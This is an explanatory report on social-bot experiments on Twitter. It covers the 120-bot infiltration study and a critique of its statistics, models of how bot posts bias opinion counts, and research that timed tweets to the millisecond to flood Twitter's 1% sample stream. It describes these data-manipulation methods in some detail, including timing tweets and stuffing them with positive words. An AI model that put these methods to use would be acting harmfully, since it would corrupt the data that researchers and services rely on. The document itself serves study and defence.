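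Some researchers reply that their bots did nothing harmful. Mønsted and colleagues, who also had ethics approval, describe their hashtags as positive messages. Most were, but one spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. On aNobii, a program that only visited public pages still upset people. Several users wrote that they felt watched or that the visits violated their privacy. After the suggestions of November 2011, opposing groups formed to defend and criticise the account. The rules of the Twitter contest required secrecy, and the organisers' list of targets seems to have included children, because one team programmed its bot to avoid users it judged to be under 18.

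Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues defend their experiment by pointing to its small scale. Their bots shared nearly 40,000 tweets in total, a tiny number compared with Twitter's daily volume, and all of those tweets were already popular. This defense is reasonable for the effect on Twitter as a whole, but less convincing for a service that follows one narrow subject. The researchers deleted their accounts afterward, but this would not have corrected any counts that others had already made.

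Sumner and Wald showed that researchers can obtain some consent without revealing exactly what will happen. Their participants had agreed to receive an unsolicited tweet, though not specifically one from a bot. However, these volunteers may have been unusually willing to respond. Researchers can also obtain consent on private servers, and Radivojevic's team avoided the need for it on public platforms by not interacting with users. These methods are easier to defend than secret experiments, but none measures how unsuspecting people respond to a bot on a public network.

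## What did the 120-bot experiment on Twitter show?

Earlier tests had established that people accept bots, but most used only one kind of bot, so they couldn't show which of a bot's habits led people to accept it. To find out, Freitas and colleagues released 120 Twitter bots around the beginning of 2014 that differed in four planned ways. They recorded who followed and responded to the bots for 30 days, then calculated how much each difference had mattered.

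The work exists in four versions, which disagree about some of the results. *Bots sociais* (Freitas, 2014), a master's thesis in Portuguese, came first. The team's preprint followed in the same year, and a conference paper came out in 2015. *An empirical study of socialbot infiltration strategies in the Twitter social network* (Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest published account.

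### How the bots worked

The researchers varied four attributes:

- **Gender.** Half of the bots had a man's name and photo, and half had a woman's.
- **Activity.** High-activity bots waited a random 1 to 60 minutes between actions, and low-activity bots waited 1 to 120 minutes.
- **Text.** Half of the bots only copied other people's tweets. The rest also used a program that generated new ones.
- **Targets.** Each bot tried to attract one of three groups of 200 people.

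This makes 24 combinations, with five bots for each.

The researchers checked by hand that every target was a person who wrote in English and had tweeted recently. They drew the first group at random from Twitter. The second consisted of software developers, found by searching for tweets containing "jQuery", "javascript" or "nodejs". For the third, they started from @jeresig, the account of the creator of jQuery, a programming tool, and picked 200 developers around it who were densely connected to one another. These developers had more followers than the people in the other two groups.

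Whenever a bot became active, it either posted a new tweet or retweeted one from an account it followed, with equal probability. It then followed between one and five of its targets, along with some of the people who had followed it. All the bots were inactive from 10 p.m. to 9 a.m. Pacific time. A high-activity bot would post about 26 times a day and a low-activity bot about 13 times, which is still a lot for a person. Either kind could have followed all 200 of its targets within a week, so for most of the month the two kinds probably differed mainly in how much they posted.

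To make the bots look like real users, volunteers chose photos of people who looked like typical students, and each bot posted ten tweets before it approached anyone. Each bot also started with some followers, because bots with the same targets followed one another. To avoid spammers, the bots followed a stranger back only if the stranger's follower count was more than half the number of accounts the stranger followed.

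### The text generator

A bot that copied tweets searched the free 1% sample of Twitter for a tweet containing any of the 20 words its targets used most, then posted it as its own. Freitas admits in the thesis that some of these words, such as "people" and "day", were too general to pick out relevant tweets.

A Markov generator wrote new tweets by building each sentence one word at a time, choosing each word according to what usually follows the words just before it. The researchers illustrate it with three sample sentences: "I like turtles", "I like rabbits" and "I don't like snails". All three begin with "I", so every generated sentence does too. "Like" follows "I" twice and "don't" follows it once, so the generator picks "like" with probability 2/3 and "don't" with probability 1/3. After "don't" it always picks "like", and after "like" it picks each animal with probability 1/3. It can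 therefore produce "I don't like rabbits", which isn't in the samples, with probability 1/3 × 1 × 1/3, or 1/9.

The bots used a version that looks at the previous two words instead of one, which makes the text more coherent but less original. With only the three samples to learn from, it could only repeat them, because "don't like" is always followed by "snails". The researchers instead gave it recent tweets by each bot's targets. Some of the output could pass for a person's, such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see", but some could not, such as "Why isn't go in the morning! night y'all".

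Bots with the generator used it for half of their new tweets. About half of a bot's posts were retweets, so generated text made up only about a quarter of these bots' posts.

### What the bots achieved

Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 bots during the month. Freitas and colleagues present the survival of the other 82 as a weakness in Twitter's defences, although they concede in the 2015 paper that Twitter was justified in leaving those accounts alone because the bots had not spammed anybody.

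According to the 2014 versions, the bots received 4,999 follows from 1,952 users. They also received 2,128 message-based interactions, including replies, mentions, retweets and likes, from 1,187 users. More than 20% of the bots gained over 100 followers, while 46% of all Twitter users at the time had fewer than 100.

Those totals average about 42 follows and 18 interactions per bot. At the planned rates, the bots would have posted about 60,000 times, or roughly 30 times for each interaction they received. Most of the interactions took little effort. Freitas and colleagues report that 33% were likes and 29% were retweets, while only 7% were replies. The 120 bots were not especially engaging, since the winner of the Web Ecology contest had drawn about eleven times as many responses as the average bot here in half the time. But the experiment showed that even mediocre bots can collect an audience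 without anyone supervising them.

It's less clear who was in that audience. The three groups contained only 600 targets, so the bots had not targeted at least 1,352 of their 1,952 followers. Some of these were probably bots themselves. The average number of followers fell slightly in the first two or three days, which the researchers attribute to other automated accounts that followed their bots, then unfollowed them when the bots didn't follow back.

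Bots that targeted the unconnected developers gained the most followers and interactions, and those that targeted the connected developers gained the fewest. The researchers conclude that a tightly connected group is much harder to infiltrate. They contrast this with the Facebook study by Elyashar and colleagues, whose bots befriended employees of particular organisations.

That conclusion is plausible, since people in a close community may notice a stranger. But the connected developers were also more popular than the other targets, and popular users may be less inclined to follow back. The follower counts also include people from outside the target group, so they don't show how many of the 200 connected developers followed a bot.

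### Klout scores

The researchers also recorded each bot's Klout score, a measure of influence out of 100 based partly on followers, retweets and the influence of the people who responded to the account. Messias, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) tested in *Social Bots* whether bots could manipulate such scores, because media companies might base marketing campaigns on them.

A fifth of the 120 bots scored above 35 within the month, and the best three scored 42, 39 and 39. The 2014 preprint compares them with computer scientists who had spent years on social media. Several of the scientists scored higher than the bots, but Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the four researchers who ran the experiment, scored only 27. The published versions instead compare the bots with staff at Facebook, LinkedIn, Microsoft and IBM, who scored between 40 and 48.

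A high Klout score doesn't show that anyone believed or even read a bot's tweets. The score also depended partly on the bots' own cooperation. Each bot began with up to 39 fellow bots among its followers, and because bots retweeted the accounts they followed, they would sometimes have retweeted one another. The researchers could leave fellow bots out of their own counts, but not out of a score that Klout calculated. A real attacker would use the same trick, so the scores are still good evidence that Klout can be manipulated, but they are weaker evidence that real people accepted the bots.

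The top three bots were all female and highly active, posted only copied text, and targeted the unconnected developers. Only five of the 120 bots had that combination of settings. If the settings had made no difference, the chance of the top three all sharing one combination would have been less than one in 500. So the settings, or something that went along with them, probably mattered.

### How the researchers compared the strategies

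To estimate how much each attribute mattered, the researchers used a 2ᵏ factorial design. This is an experiment with *k* factors, each of which takes only two values, that tries every combination. Here *k* was 3 (gender, activity and text), which gives eight combinations. The researchers repeated the analysis for each target group and for each measure of success. (They give the total as 216 experiments, but 3 × 3 × 8 is 72.)

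They coded the two values of each factor as −1 and +1:

| Factor | −1 | +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (*G*) | Female | Male |
| Activity (*A*) | Low | High |
| Posting method (*P*) | Copied text only | Copied and generated text |

Their model has the form *y* = *Q*₀ + Σ*Q*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Written out in full, it is:

*y* = *Q*₀ + *Q*₁*G* + *Q*₂*A* + *Q*₃*P* + *Q*₄*GA* + *Q*₅*GP* + *Q*₆*AP* + *Q*₇*GAP*

Here *y* is the result for one combination, such as its average number of followers, and *Q*₀ is the average over all eight combinations. Each other *Q* is the effect of one factor or of several together. A term such as *AP* is the product of the two factors' codes. It allows the effect of activity to differ between the two kinds of text.

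An invented example with only two factors shows how this works. Suppose that the average numbers of followers were:

| | Copied text only | Copied and generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 30 | 30 |
| High activity | 50 | 90 |

The overall average is 50 followers. High-activity bots average 70 and low-activity bots 30, each 20 away from the overall average, so the *Q* for activity is 20. The same calculation gives 10 for the posting method. The product term is also 10, because generated text raises the follower count only for highly active bots. For highly active bots with generated text, the model gives 50 + 20 + 10 + 10, which is the 90 in the table.

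The researchers then calculated what share of the total variation each effect explains, SSᵢ/SSₜ. SSₜ is the sum of the squared differences between each combination's result and the overall average. In the example it is 400 + 400 + 0 + 1,600 = 2,400. SSᵢ, the part due to one effect, is the number of combinations times the square of that effect's *Q*. For activity that is 4 × 20² = 1,600, or 67% of the total. The posting method and the product term explain about 17% each.

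For the bots that targeted random users, the 2014 versions divide the variation in followers like this:

| Effect | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Activity | 53.75% |
| Activity with posting method | 20.10% |
| Posting method | 12.44% |
| Gender | 7.43% |
| Gender with activity | 5.20% |
| Gender with posting method | 0.85% |
| All three together | 0.23% |

Activity was the most important factor, and the 20.10% means that its effect depended considerably on the kind of text. But the shares come from squared effects, so they exaggerate the differences between effects. Activity's share is more than four times the posting method's, but its effect on the number of followers was only about twice as large. Squaring also removes the direction of an effect, so it's impossible to tell from the 20.10% whether generated text helped the more active bots or the less active ones.

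The percentages describe the differences among eight averages, so a factor could explain nearly all of the variation even if every combination had almost the same number of followers. The preprint's description of activity as "53.75% responsible for deciding the number of followers" is therefore wrong, as is Freitas's statement in the thesis that activity accounted for up to 70% of a group's followers.

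### The missing allowance for chance

The seven shares in the table add up to exactly 100% because the model uses eight *Q*s to describe eight averages and so always fits perfectly. This leaves no share for chance, although two bots with identical settings would not have gained identical numbers of followers.

The experiment could have measured this luck by comparing the five bots in each combination. If those five differed widely, small differences between combinations would mean little. But the researchers averaged the bots in each combination before calculating the shares, which discarded the variation among them.

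If none of the attributes had mattered, chance alone would have given the seven effects an average share of 14.3% each. The posting method's share, 12.44%, is below that. Even if activity's share is real, the other six effects split the remaining 46%, an average of nearly 8% each, so 12.44% is not remarkable.

The evidence for activity itself is stronger. It accounted for the largest share of the variation in followers in all three target groups, including 72.65% for the unconnected developers and 49.27% for the connected ones. Chance alone would rank activity first in all three groups in only one of every 343 experiments.

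The evidence that a bot's gender mattered is weaker. Gender made no clear difference across all the bots, but it explained 20.52% of the variation in followers among those that targeted connected developers, who preferred bots with female profiles. The researchers suggest that some groups favour one gender. By a rough calculation, if only activity mattered, gender would still appear to explain at least this much of the variation by chance about one time in eight. The effect may be real, since the Facebook experiment also found that people accepted friend requests from female bots more often, but the Twitter result is only weak evidence for it.

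### Why the order of creation matters

The researchers numbered the bots in the order they created them, over 20 days, and built them in four blocks:

| Bots | Activity | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | High | Copied only |
| 31–60 | High | Copied and generated |
| 61–90 | Low | Copied only |
| 91–120 | Low | Copied and generated |

The paper reports that a large majority of the suspended bots had numbers between 90 and 120. That is almost exactly the last block, so most of the bots that Twitter suspended were new, were less active and used generated text.

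One explanation the researchers offer is that Twitter had probably become suspicious of so many new accounts from related addresses, since they had run all 120 bots from 12 internet addresses, ten bots to each. The other is that the poor quality of the generated text exposed some bots. Late creation is the better explanation, because bots 31 to 60 used the same generator and posted about twice as often, yet Twitter seems to have left most of them alone.

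Most of the bots that Twitter suspended in the experiment were low-activity ones, although the researchers also warn that more active bots are more likely to be caught. Their warning may still be true in general.

The suspensions also distort the comparison of strategies, because the researchers excluded the suspended bots from it. Most of the surviving bots with generated text came from the high-activity block, whereas those with copied text came from both a high-activity and a low-activity block. Since more active bots gained more followers and interactions, the bots with generated text would have done better on average even if the type of text made no difference.

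This undermines one of the study's best-known findings. The bots with generated text received many more interactions, and the researchers inferred that Twitter users can't tell a simple program's sentences from a person's. MIT Technology Review's *How Advanced Socialbots Have Infiltrated Twitter* presented this as one of the more surprising results. The imbalance in activity weakens the inference, and so does the mix of posts. People had written about three-quarters of what these bots posted, and the comparison doesn't show which posts received the likes and retweets. The experiment didn't test whether users could spot generated text, though they may well have been poor at it, since plenty of real tweets are incoherent.

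The factorial analysis avoids this imbalance in principle because it treats each combination separately, but it needs at least one surviving bot in every combination. The last block contained 30 bots in six combinations. If two-thirds of the 38 suspensions fell there, only about five bots would have survived across all six. Freitas writes that each average covers "up to" five bots. The later versions omit "up to", but the averages can't all cover five bots when 38 are missing.

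Some of the apparent benefit of activity could come from account age, because the researchers created all the high-activity bots before any of the low-activity ones. If they worked at a steady pace, the high-activity accounts were about ten days older on average when the 30 days began. Posting more probably made some difference, but the experiment can't give a reliable figure for how much it helped.

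The comparisons by gender and target group don't have this weakness. The researchers created the bots in sets of six, with one male and one female bot for each target group, so the late suspensions should have affected each gender and target group about equally.

### Did the bots count one another as followers?

Freitas and colleagues stated in 2015 that they did not count follows from their own bots in the 4,999 they reported. This matters because the 40 bots in each target group followed one another, which makes 1,560 follows per group and 4,680 in total, worryingly close to 4,999. The number of followers also shows that the 4,999 can't include all 4,680. The follows came from 1,952 different users. Even if all 120 bots were among them, the other 1,832 users must have made at least one follow each, which leaves at most 3,167 from the bots.

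The graphs of average followers may count fellow bots, which would exaggerate each bot's popularity by up to 39 followers. Their scales begin at 30 followers, about where a bot would start if its fellow bots counted. The dataset that Freitas and colleagues released also contains the follower count shown on each bot's profile, which would normally include fellow bots. The claim that more than 20% of the bots had over 100 followers could have the same problem. This is only a suspicion, but the researchers could check it, because their dataset also records whether each interaction came from a target, another user or a bot.

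The published versions revise several of the results:

| | Thesis and preprint (2014) | Published versions (2015, 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | 4,999 | 4,601 |
| Different followers | 1,952 | 1,952 |
| Interactions | 2,128 | 1,991 |
| Different users who interacted | 1,187 | 1,187 |
| Activity's share, random targets | 53.75% | 61.9% |
| Activity with posting method | 20.10% | 14.3% |
| Posting method | 12.44% | 16.9% |

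The researchers don't explain the changes. The correction seems to have concerned the bots that targeted random users, because the follower shares for the two groups of developers stayed the same apart from rounding. The researchers probably hadn't removed follows from their own bots, since that should also have reduced the number of different followers. The correction also swapped the second and third largest effects, which is another reason to give their order little weight.

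The thesis also gives inconsistent totals. Its abstract reports 5,966 interactions with 2,637 users, while its main text has the same totals as the preprint. The 2,637 users could be everyone who followed or interacted with a bot, if about 500 people did both. The 5,966 interactions are harder to explain, because the follows and interactions in the main text add up to 7,127.

These discrepancies do not change the basic result that most of the bots survived for a month and well over a thousand accounts followed them.

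### What the experiment didn't measure

The thesis and the preprint both present the experiment as a warning to services that use Twitter data. The 2016 article ends by questioning the validity of any service that doesn't try to separate bots from real users. But the researchers never measured the output of such a service, with or without the bots' tweets.

The bots copied and remixed whatever their targets talked about, so they didn't promote a candidate or product, or report an illness. The experiment therefore tested whether bots could gain an audience, but not whether that audience would repeat a false claim. Freitas and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that it was still unclear how much socialbots could influence people's decisions, and leave the question to future work.

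The bots would have had a tiny effect on some services. One that used the 1% sample would have received about 600 of the bots' roughly 60,000 posts over the month, among some 150 million other tweets, or about four in a million. Bot posts might have made up a much larger share of the tweets counted by a service that tracked a single programming tool, because a third of the bots copied tweets containing the favourite words of the unconnected developers and another third copied tweets containing those of the connected developers. The researchers knew which accounts were false, so they could have removed the bots' tweets from such a count and seen whether the result changed.

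## How can a small number of accounts distort the data a service collects?

Most services count posts on one subject rather than all of Twitter, and a hundred accounts can make up a large share of the posts on one subject. Their share of all tweets would be far smaller. The bots in Freitas's experiment, for example, would have supplied about four in every million tweets of the sample stream.

Suppose a service reports what proportion of the posts about a mayor are favourable. Let *p* be that proportion among real users' posts, *q* the proportion among the bots' posts, and *e* the bots' share of everything the service collects. The service then reports:

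(1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*

Suppose a service collects 10,000 real posts about a town's mayor, half of them favourable, and 100 bots each add 20 favourable posts. The bots supply 2,000 of the 12,000 posts, so their share of the posts, *e*, is one-sixth, and the favourable share of their posts, *q*, is 1. The service reports that 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 1, or 58.3%, of posts are favourable, so an evenly divided town seems to favour the mayor by almost 17 points.

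Suppose that the 10,000 real posts came from 8,000 people, also evenly split, and that the service counts each account once. The 100 bots are then only 1.2% of the 8,100 accounts, and the reported figure is 50.6%. The bots had a larger effect on the first count because each posted 20 times, while the average real user posted 1.25 times.

Subtracting *p* from the formula leaves the error, *e*(*q* − *p*). The error is zero if the bots express the same mix of opinions as everyone else, however many bots there are. Freitas's bots may have come close to matching that mix, because they copied and remixed their targets' tweets. They would still have inflated a count of posts, because the total is 20% too high when bots supply one-sixth of it.

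Bot posts distort the data less as the topic grows. If 48% of a million real posts favour a mayor, 2,000 favourable bot posts raise that share by only a tenth of a point. In a small and close contest, very few bots are needed. Among 10,000 real posts, 400 favourable bot posts would lift the mayor from 48% to 50%, and 20 bots could write them by posting 20 times each.

Posting on Twitter was very uneven even without an attack. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) covers almost every tweet from 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million from 40 million accounts. Just 0.44% of those accounts sent half of the tweets, and fewer than 100 accounts sent about 1%. More than 95% sent only one or two. A service that counts posts therefore mostly measures a small minority of accounts, and a bot that posts 20 times a day immediately becomes part of that minority.

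Counting accounts instead of posts makes an attack more expensive but does not prevent it. If 2,000 bots each posted once, the mayor's share of accounts would rise to 60%. At four cents each, the median price merchants charged in 2013, those accounts would have cost $80.

A service also cannot recover the true figure just by running the formula backwards. Suppose it reported that 58.3% of posts were favourable and knew that bots had written one-sixth of them all, but not which ones. The true figure among real users could be anywhere from 50%, if every bot post was favourable, to 70%, if none was. In practice, the bots' share of posts, *e*, is also uncertain. A bot detector rated nearly 20% of the accounts in the 24-hour collection as more likely bots than not, but that is a share of all active accounts and a poor guide to the share of posts on a single topic.

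### When does a bot need followers?

A bot needs no followers to distort data that a service collects by keyword. It only has to use the word in its posts. To test whether such data is complete, Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, sent 3,400 tweets from ten accounts in two and a half hours, all containing the same random string of 42 characters. They searched for the string with two versions of the live keyword filter and twice in Twitter's archive, and all four collections contained every tweet. Complete data on a small topic is useful to researchers, but it also includes every bot post that contains the keyword.

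Twitter's trends list also depends on how often people use a word, and *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in Twitter* (2017) includes fake trends among the threats from bots.

Follower counts affect the data when a service gives more weight to influential accounts. The accounts that tweeted during those 24 hours in 2022 had 2,123 followers on average, but the median was only 99, because a few accounts had millions. Freitas's bots gained about 42 follows each. If the service in the example weighted each post by its author's followers, and both averages applied, the bots' share would fall from 16.7% to about 0.4%. But a single bot with 100,000 followers that posted 20 times would have a share of 8.6%. Weighting by followers therefore protects the service well against many unpopular bots but leaves it very vulnerable to one popular bot. Replies and likes have a similar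 effect if the service reads only the posts with the most engagement.

How long a bot has to survive depends on when the service collects its data. A live earthquake alert needs only a few minutes of posts, so a bot can distort it even if Twitter suspends the account that evening. A researcher who searches the archive a year later will find only the tweets that remain. In 2022, Pfeffer and Mooseder's team looked for 165,267 tweets from 2011 to 2014 and could not find 90,908 of them, or 55%. Most of the missing tweets were no longer on the platform, and users had made most of the others private. The team also cites a comparison by Kim and colleagues (2020), which found that archive data may understate the number of bot tweets. Two studies of the same event can therefore contain different numbers of bot tweets just because one collected its data later.

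Infiltration matters most when real people repeat what a bot has posted. Retweets made up 50.7% of the tweets in the 24-hour collection, so much of what any service collects is repeated content. According to *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017), people retweeted bots that posted low-credibility content as much as they retweeted other people.

In the count of accounts, the mayor's share rises from 50.6% to 52.4% if the 100 bots persuade 300 people who would otherwise have stayed silent to repost their praise of the mayor. If the service then removes every bot, it still reports 51.8%, because the 300 people are real. Whether the remaining 1.8-point increase is an error depends on what the service claims to measure. Those people did post, but they may have been passing on an invented story about a new bus route.

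### How Twitter chose the sample

A service that used the 1% sample stream instead of keywords should have collected about the same share of bot posts as Twitter had overall. If the stream selected posts at random, it would have included real posts and bot posts at the same rate.

For a time, the evidence suggested that Twitter chose the tweets in its sample at random. Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014), in *When is it Biased?*, compared the ranking of popular hashtags in the sample with their ranking in the complete stream. The two matched about as well as would be expected from a random sample.

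In the same year, however, Kergl, Roedler and Seeber worked out how Twitter selected the tweets. Twitter's servers gave each tweet an identification number that included its arrival time to the millisecond. The 1% sample consisted of tweets that arrived between milliseconds 657 and 666 of any second, which is ten milliseconds out of a thousand. The 10% stream that Twitter gave to selected academics used milliseconds 657 to 756, so it included the entire 1% sample. Customers who paid for a 10% stream got tweets from a different set of 100 milliseconds.

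This rule does not depend on a tweet's content, and people cannot time a post to the nearest hundredth of a second while also allowing for network delay. The selection was therefore effectively random for tweets posted by people, but a program can time its posts much more precisely.

Morstatter, Dani and colleagues (2016), in *Can One Tamper with the Sample API?*, tested whether they could time tweets precisely enough to get them into Twitter's sample. They sent tweets at regular points within a second and compared the sending times with the arrival times in the tweets' identification numbers. The delay was steady, averaging 171 milliseconds. They then wrote a program that kept estimating the delay from its last few tweets and adjusted its timing to match. In five runs of 100 tweets, an average of 82% entered the sample, compared with 1% of tweets sent normally.

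### The experiment before the 2016 election

That test showed that timed tweets could get into the sample, but 500 tweets would not noticeably change the data on a big topic. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter (2018), in *Tampering with Twitter’s Sample API*, tried to make such a change. In late October and early November 2016, just before the US presidential election, they used 100 accounts and one office computer to send about 21,000 tweets in short bursts. The 1% sample included 15,207 of them, compared with about 210 expected by chance.

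Their clearest result concerned the hashtag #trump, which both supporters and critics of Donald Trump used. The researchers sent 2,000 tweets with the hashtag, and 1,222 entered the sample. A random 1% sample would have included about 20, and even 40 would have been very unlikely. The 1,222 tweets quadrupled the hashtag's apparent activity. An analyst who treated the sample as random would have multiplied by 100 and concluded that people had posted about 122,000 more tweets about Trump.

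The quadrupling also gives a rough idea of how much the timing added. If the bots' tweets made up three-quarters of the #trump tweets in the sample, there were about 400 real ones, which would represent about 40,000 on all of Twitter. The 2,000 bot tweets would have increased that full count by about 5%.

The example of the mayor shows the same thing. Here the 100 bots time their 2,000 posts as successfully as the researchers did:

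| | Real posts | Bot posts | Bots' share | Reported as favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10,000 | 2,000 | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Random 1% sample | 100 | 20 | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| 1% sample with timed bots | 100 | 1,222 | 92.4% | 96.2% |

The researchers also wanted to change the emotion that the tweets seemed to express. They measured emotion with LIWC, a widely used program that counts words from a dictionary of emotional terms, and filled their own tweets with random words that the dictionary marks as positive. One read "#trump plays shares casual luck loves". Although these were the last days of a bitter campaign, the score for positive emotion under #trump rose tenfold.

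For #trump, the researchers had switched all the accounts on and off together, which produced a sudden block of activity that an analyst might have noticed. For #imwithher, a hashtag used by Hillary Clinton's supporters, they varied the rate so that activity rose and fell smoothly, as in a real conversation. This mostly worked, apart from gaps when their program stopped running.

The experiment is better evidence of a threat to data-gathering services than any of the infiltration tests, because the researchers calculated a result with and without the bots and showed that it changed. The accounts did this without infiltration. They needed no followers, replies or readers, and no reader would have taken the tweets for somebody's opinion. The experiment's weakness is that the researchers did the analysis themselves, on uncleaned data. A service that discarded gibberish would have thrown out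 the tweets about luck and love, though perhaps not those the researchers had assembled from other people's text.

The researchers also cleaned up more thoroughly than most. They deleted the tweets, which made Twitter send deletion notices to everyone collecting the stream, and published the IDs of all 15,207 tweets so that other researchers could remove them. These steps would not have corrected charts already published.

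### Had anybody else done it?

Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter then searched for other accounts that appeared in the sample too often. They applied two tests to the 1,000 accounts with the most tweets in the 1% sample during October and November 2016.

Twitter allowed 2,400 tweets a day, so even an account that posted the maximum should have averaged 24 a day in the 1% sample. In one test, the researchers looked for accounts that reached twice that number, 48, on at least seven days.

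The other was of timing. They divided the 100 milliseconds of the academic 10% stream into ten equal slices and measured how evenly each account's tweets were spread across them, using Shannon entropy:

*η* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log₂ *P*ᵢ / log₂ 10

Here *P*ᵢ is the share of the account's tweets that fell in slice *i*. An account with a tenth of its tweets in every slice scores 1, one with half in each of two slices scores 0.30, and one with all its tweets in one slice scores 0. In simulations, accounts that tweeted at random moments scored between 0.985 and 1, so the researchers treated any lower score as suspicious.

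Researchers found five accounts that had probably cheated, and about a dozen when they included other periods. All linked to websites thousands of times, seemingly to attract clicks. Another 39 accounts had normal timing but posted far more than the daily limit, apparently with Twitter's permission. They belonged to companies or promoted products, and one, a major credit card company, sent at least 10,000 tweets on several days. Such accounts inflate keyword counts as well as the sample.

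The researchers concluded that nobody seemed to be tampering with the sample deliberately on a large scale. Their tests are reassuring about heavy posters but could easily have missed an attack like their own. Their 100 accounts put an average of 152 tweets each into the sample, enough for only three days at 48 a day. An operator who spread the tweets over many accounts would have stayed below the seven-day threshold and probably out of the top 1,000.

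### Distortion by accident

The same search turned up 11 accounts that were unintentionally overrepresented in the sample. They were harmless automated accounts, such as those that post a weather station's temperature every ten minutes. A program that posts on a fixed schedule tends to send at the same millisecond each time, and because the network delay is fairly steady, its tweets also arrive at about the same millisecond. Most of them enter the sample if that millisecond falls inside the window, and almost none do otherwise.

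To measure this effect, the researchers ran a bot that tweeted every 42 seconds and made no attempt to hit or miss the window. It sent 4,512 tweets. A random 1% sample would have contained about 45 of them, but the real sample contained none. More than half of the tweets arrived in the same ten-millisecond part of a second, about a tenth of a second too late for the window. If all the tweets had arrived at random moments, the chance of every one missing the window would have been 0.99⁴⁵¹², or about 2 in 10²⁰.

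The researchers call the result a "flipped sample". If 1,000 weather bots, one for each station, tweet every ten minutes, they produce 144,000 tweets a day. A random 1% sample would contain about 1,440 of these, from roughly three-quarters of the stations. The flipped sample might also contain 1,440, but nearly all of them would come from ten stations. Checking the number of tweets would not reveal the problem, but a map made from them would leave out almost the whole country.

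Scheduled posting is common. In the 24-hour collection of 2022, the first minute of each hour had on average 15.5% more tweets than the minute before. The researchers attribute this increase mostly to bots and to other scheduled posts such as news.

The number of accounts that distorted the sample in this way is harder to estimate. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter put it at between 1.3 and 2.2 million. They seem to have applied the share of scheduled bots in their own dataset, 4.5%, to all the bots that might exist on Twitter. But that dataset consisted of accounts that stood out in the sample, and accounts that appear in the sample too often are bound to stand out, so the true figure could be far lower.

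### Would random selection solve the problem?

The flaw was that Twitter selected tweets by their timing, which the sender could influence. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter's main proposal is for Twitter to draw a random number whenever a tweet arrives and admit the tweet with a probability of 1%. Timing would then not affect selection, and weather bots would appear in proportion to how much they posted.

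They recognised that Twitter might have had a reason for its rule. If several servers hold copies of a tweet, the servers must all reach the same decision about it, which is easy when the decision depends on the tweet's identification number and harder when each server draws its own random number. For that case, they suggested scattering the chosen milliseconds and changing them periodically according to a signal inside Twitter. This would make an attack harder but not impossible, since they had found accounts that landed more than 90% of their tweets on one particular millisecond. They also considered a formula that turns each tweet's text into a yes or no. Outsiders would struggle to work it out, but it might accidentally favour certain words or languages. Morstatter and Dani's team had proposed changing the identification numbers instead, either by adding random digits to the time or by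 generating the numbers in advance.

Any of these would have removed the advantage that timing gave to bots, but not the bots themselves. In the table above, random selection lowers the mayor's figure from 96.2% to 58.3%, which is still above the true figure of 50%.

### Did Twitter fix it?

There is no public evidence that Twitter ever adopted random selection. A similar weakness remained in a different stream the year after the paper came out. The live keyword filter omitted some tweets when more than 50 matching tweets arrived per second. In *Variation across Scales*, Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020) studied the omitted tweets, using tweets from two weeks of October 2019 that contained any of 25 words linked to cyberbullying. They collected a nearly complete set by dividing the words and languages among eight connections, then compared it with the tweets from a single connection.

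The single connection received 53% of the tweets overall, but all of those that arrived at millisecond 657 of a second and only 6% of those at millisecond 550. Wu and colleagues point out that a bot could use this to get more of its posts counted or to hide them from researchers. The possible gain was about double, compared with eighty times in the sample stream, and it existed only on topics busy enough to exceed the limit. Dividing the keywords among several connections avoided most of the problem.

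Researchers continued to use the 1% sample, but with a warning. *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (2022), a study of how Twitter's longer character limit changed what people wrote, states that the sample "cannot be regarded as fully random".

By then Twitter was replacing the old stream with a new version. In a 2022 discussion, igorbrigadir, a developer writing software to imitate the samples, tentatively suggested that the new stream also selected tweets by millisecond, but with different windows. His pattern can't be the whole rule, because it would admit 10% of tweets instead of 1%. Twitter planned to close the old stream on 31 October 2022, according to the Digital Methods Initiative's *The Future of TCAT* (2022), a notice to users of a research tool that depended on that stream.

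X's guide for developers who were switching, *Standard v1.1 compared to Twitter API v2*, lists the differences between the two versions, but none in how they select tweets. The company's *Changelog* for August 2021 to June 2025 doesn't announce a change either. X may have fixed the flaw without announcing it. In November 2026, its page on the 10% stream, *Decahose stream*, still described "a realtime sampling algorithm which randomly selects the data" and gave no further details.

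The end of free access in 2023 certainly changed who could get the data. An Enterprise contract then cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to the journalism site Nieman Lab (2023). Academics had previously paid little for the 10% stream, which supplied about a billion tweets a month. In an open letter, a coalition of researchers calculated that the most expensive contract would supply 80% fewer tweets at about 400 times the price. Twitter then told universities to pay $42,000 a month or delete the data they had already collected, according to 9to5Mac (2023). Any university that deleted its data could no longer check its old samples for timed bots.

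Both sample streams still existed in 2026, but X's *Introduction* to them directs developers to its Enterprise sales team for access. Far fewer people now rely on the sample as a result, which makes the flaw less important, but the restriction also makes it harder to investigate. Sending 21,000 posts again would cost about $315 at X's July 2026 prices. To learn how many of them reached the sample, researchers would need an Enterprise contract, and if they used undeclared bots, they would also need X's written agreement to publish the result.

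## Have bots corrupted real services and studies?

In the sample-stream experiment, researchers proved that bots can change a result, but they had set up the test themselves. Outside such tests, the clearest case comes from Turkey, where operators sold false entries in Twitter's list of trends for years. One of those entries misled several academic studies. For most other services, the evidence shows only that the data contained bots.

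Few of the known cases depended on socialbots in the strict sense:

| System | What the accounts did | What changed | Socialbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's live search results, 2010 | Repeated attacks on a Senate candidate | Attacks appeared high on the results page | Mostly unknown; nine were openly hostile bots |
| Twitter trends in Turkey, from 2015 | Posted nonsense, then deleted it | False trends, and studies that misread one | No, and many were hijacked |
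| Stock-market data, 2017 | Named obscure stocks beside popular ones | No changed price or forecast shown | Closer to spam |
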